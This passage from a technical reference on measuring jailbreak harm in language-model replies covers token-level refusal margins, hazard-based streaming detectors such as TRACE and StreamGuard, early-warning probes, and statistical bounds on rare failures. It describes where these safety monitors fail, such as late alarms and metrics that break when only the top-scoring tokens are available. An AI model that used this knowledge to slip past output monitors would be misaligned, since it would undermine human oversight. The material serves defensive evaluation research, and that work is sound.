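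The crossing time is a poor indicator of refusal. The rule stopped none of the 41 harmful replies to the multi-turn attack, so refusal words must have led early in all of them. It also stopped no replies to plain harmless requests, which implies refusal words led early in those too. One likely reason is that TLO splits phrases into separate tokens, so "I have to refuse" puts ordinary words such as "have" and "to" on the refusal list.

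The rule did worse on harmless requests written in an attack's format, stopping 46.0% of the replies to them. Park and colleagues then also required the margin before the reply to be low. False stops fell to 12.6%, but the reduction in ASR shrank from 26.5 to 17.1 percentage points. On Mistral, the rule still stopped 44.4% of these harmless replies.

The average margin over the first five tokens predicted whether an attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.771. This is only slightly better than the 0.748 from a search for refusal keywords, and the two 95% intervals overlap. Differences between the 12 combinations of model and attack also raise the pooled figure somewhat, since a score can do well by varying with the attack in use. Within combinations, the AUROC averaged 0.717 and ranged from 0.52, close to chance, for the multi-turn attack on Qwen to 0.96 for GCG on Llama.

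The replies were only about 64 tokens long, so the study can't show what happens after that. TLO also needs the model's scores for every token on its lists. When Park and colleagues kept only the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each step, as a commercial interface might, just 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens remained and the margin became useless. Another language would need new lists, and the existing English lists suited Qwen poorly. Under two of the three attacks, Qwen's margin moved in the opposite direction from the one its internal refusal signal predicted.

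### A hazard learned from whole-reply labels

A detector can also learn to output a hazard directly. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained one that reads a model's internal activations at each token and produces a number $q_t$ between 0 and 1. It accumulates these numbers into a running risk:

$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i)$$

If $q_t$ were the true hazard of onset and nothing else ended a reply, $R_t$ would be the probability that harm has begun by token $t$. But the training data only label each complete reply as harmful or not. The loss compares this label with the final risk $R_T$, where $T$ is here the length of the reply rather than the position of onset.

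Such labels can't determine where in a reply the hazard belongs. To see why, write $a_t=-\ln(1-q_t)$, which gives

$$R_T=1-\exp\Bigl(-\sum_t a_t\Bigr)$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the $a_t$. Up to a constant weight, the loss for a harmful reply is $-\ln R_T$, and its derivative with respect to $a_t$ is $-(1-R_T)/R_T$ at every position. Adding a given amount of hazard therefore lowers the loss equally whether it is added at the first token, the last token or anywhere between them.

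Suppose a 100-token reply is harmful and the detector gives it a final risk of 90%. These three detectors have the same loss on it, but they would raise an alarm at very different points:

| Hazard assigned by the detector | Token at which the risk passes 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% at token 1, none afterwards | 1 |
| 2.3% at every token | 31 |
| None until 90% at token 100 | 100 |

Safe replies limit where the detector can assign a high hazard, because it has to keep the hazard low for patterns that also occur in them. It can still assign a high hazard to anything that tends to accompany harm. The activations at the first token already reflect the request, so a detector could raise its risk estimate immediately for dangerous requests, much as Lenin and colleagues' first guard did. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the point where the risk crosses a threshold does not establish where harmful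 content begins.

In their results, the alarm's position varies considerably with the threshold. For InternLM's replies to one set of prompts, the median first alarm came 17.0% of the way through the reply at a threshold of 0.5, and 27.9% of the way through at a threshold chosen to give at most 5% false alarms on validation data. Both figures come from the same replies, so the harm began at the same points in both cases.

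Accumulated risk also grows with reply length because it can never fall. A constant hazard of 0.05% per token would pass 50% at token 1,386, even in a harmless reply. On one of the two benchmarks, most of the detector's false alarms were in the longest fifth of safe replies. Kelp, which tracks the highest score so far instead of accumulating risk, had the same problem, so part of the cause is that a long reply gives any detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

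Despite this, the detector did better than Kelp at its main task, with a higher F1 score in five of six comparisons when both read replies token by token. To make its hazards meaningful by position, a researcher could label the same reply at several lengths. If a reply is safe up to token 100 and harmful by token 200, the loss can reward a high value of $R_{200}-R_{100}$, the probability that the onset falls in that window. This is the interval censoring described earlier, and it would penalise a detector that put all the hazard on token 1.

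### Detecting a failure and warning of one

A monitor can identify failed replies almost perfectly and still raise the alarm too late to prevent the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) showed this for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The paper did not test harmful content, but its method would apply to any failure with a known onset.

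They sampled replies of up to 4,096 tokens from three models and had people check where each loop in the test set began. They then trained linear probes to fire from 256 tokens before the onset. Each probe's threshold allowed false alarms on at most 5% of healthy validation replies. These are the results for probes that read the model's own activations:

| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
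|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

All three probes have excellent AUROCs, but on Mistral the alarm usually comes after the loop has started. A rule that fires only when a reply hits the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999, although it can never give advance warning. The comparison with random alarms is necessary because an alarm is more likely to precede a loop by chance when the loop starts late.

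AUROC was also a poor guide to which probe to use. On Apertus, it stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the onset at the best layer as at the worst. The warnings also did not always carry over to new prompts. On two prompt sources that De Negri and colleagues kept out of training, the Llama probe's first alarm came before the loop only 20% of the time.

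Harmful replies may leave much less time for a warning. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) used the Qwen team's 813 harmful replies, and in 91% of them people had marked the first sentence as the earliest unsafe one. To warn before that sentence, a monitor would have to rely almost entirely on the request.

Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are, using 16 sampled continuations of each training prefix. It fired by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of replies, later in 2.5%, and never in 4.9%. The Qwen team's own guard had rates of 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. StreamGuard did better because it missed fewer replies, although it fired late slightly more often. The test counts an alarm at token 1 as on time and contains no safe replies, so a guard that always fired immediately would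 score 100%. Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, and found a rate of 4.5%.

### Two models with the same attack success rate

A curve over positions can distinguish models that have the same overall rate of harmful replies. In an invented example, two models each give harmful replies to 200 of 1,000 requests, with a length limit of 1,000 tokens. The first model's harmful content always begins before token 20, while the second's begins at positions spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens.

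| Harmful by token | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 20% | 2% |
| 500 | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

A test that stops every reply at token 100 would measure attack success rates of 20% and 2%, so the second model would look ten times safer. In a product that allows 1,000 tokens, the two models are equally likely to produce harm.

The shorter test also distorts the timing, so a median onset means little without the length limit. The second model's median onset is around token 500, but the median for the 20 failures that the shorter test detects is about 50.

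The second model's hazard depends on how long its harmless replies are. If all 800 of them run to token 1,000, then 900 replies are still at risk halfway through, and the hazard there is 0.2 onsets per token divided by 900, or about 0.02%. If they are all refusals that finish by token 50, only 100 replies are still at risk halfway through. The hazard is then 0.2%, nine times as high, although users see the same harmful replies.

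### What to report

No single curve covers all of this. The following set is this reference's own inference from the evidence, not an established standard:

| Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence of harm at fixed positions, such as tokens 20, 100 and 500 and the length limit | Whether the model is safe enough to release at a given reply length |
| Hazards of harmful onset and of completed refusal | Where a monitor should check most often, and what a new round of training changed |
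| Recovery curve | Whether to accept prefilled replies, and whether the model needs recovery training |
| Median onset among harmful replies | How much text to withhold until a filter has checked it |

Cumulative incidence should come first because it describes what users receive. Reporting it at fixed positions also lets researchers compare tests with different length limits at any position both tests reach.

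The two hazards help explain changes in the attack success rate (ASR), which can fall after an update simply because refusals finish sooner. To decide where to place a monitor's checks, a developer should multiply the hazard of onset at each position by the share of replies still at risk there, because a high hazard at token 900 matters little if almost no replies get that far.

Measuring the recovery curve requires a separate experiment because ordinary replies contain few harmful openings. Either model in the example could have any recovery curve. The median onset is useful only alongside the cumulative incidence, since a model that fails once in 10,000 replies can have the same median as one that fails half the time. A developer who wants to catch nearly all failures also needs to know the spread of onsets around the median.

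Reports should also give each measure separately for different kinds of request. Jiang and colleagues found that their model's predictions could match the pooled results but still be wrong within difficulty levels. For one small Gemma model with a large token limit, the predictions overestimated the chance of a correct answer on the easiest problems and underestimated it on the hardest. Pooled safety curves could similarly hide frequent failures on one type of harm behind a low average failure rate.

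### How much data a low hazard requires

A test that finds no harmful onsets still leaves some risk possible. Suppose the hazard is $h$ at each of $n$ independent token positions at risk. The probability of seeing no onsets is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-h)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. The true rate may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

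Park and colleagues' early stopping cut DeepInception's attack success rate to 0.0% on both Mistral and Gemma. But they tested only 60 prompts on each model, so by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

To show that a constant hazard is below 1 in 100,000 per token, a test needs about 300,000 independent token positions with no onset, which 300 harmless replies of 1,000 tokens each would supply. A hazard of 1 in 100,000 per token adds up to a 1% chance of harm over a 1,000-token reply. Applying the rule of three directly to the 300 replies gives the same 1% bound, so counting tokens makes the bound look stricter without adding any information.

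The calculation also assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful at the start of a reply. Bounding the hazard at token 1 alone would take 300,000 replies, because each reply has only one first token. Late positions need extra sampling because some replies end before reaching them. Bounding the average hazard over tokens 151 to 300 takes 2,000 replies that reach token 300, so if only one reply in ten gets that far, the researcher has to sample 20,000.

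A safety test needs many prompts, even if it samples many replies to each one. If one prompt in ten can draw an unsafe reply from the model, a test with ten prompts has a 35% chance of including none of those prompts.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless, and recommends asking how thorough the detection was. For language models, detection depends on the judge. If the judge misses one onset in five, the approximate 95% upper bound on the onset rate when none are detected rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$.

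Once a test finds onsets, the precision of the estimated hazard depends mainly on their number. With $d$ independent onsets, the 95% margin of error is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{d}$ of the estimate, so measuring a hazard to within 20% takes about 96 onsets in each band of positions. Many of the tests described here produced fewer harmful replies than that in total.
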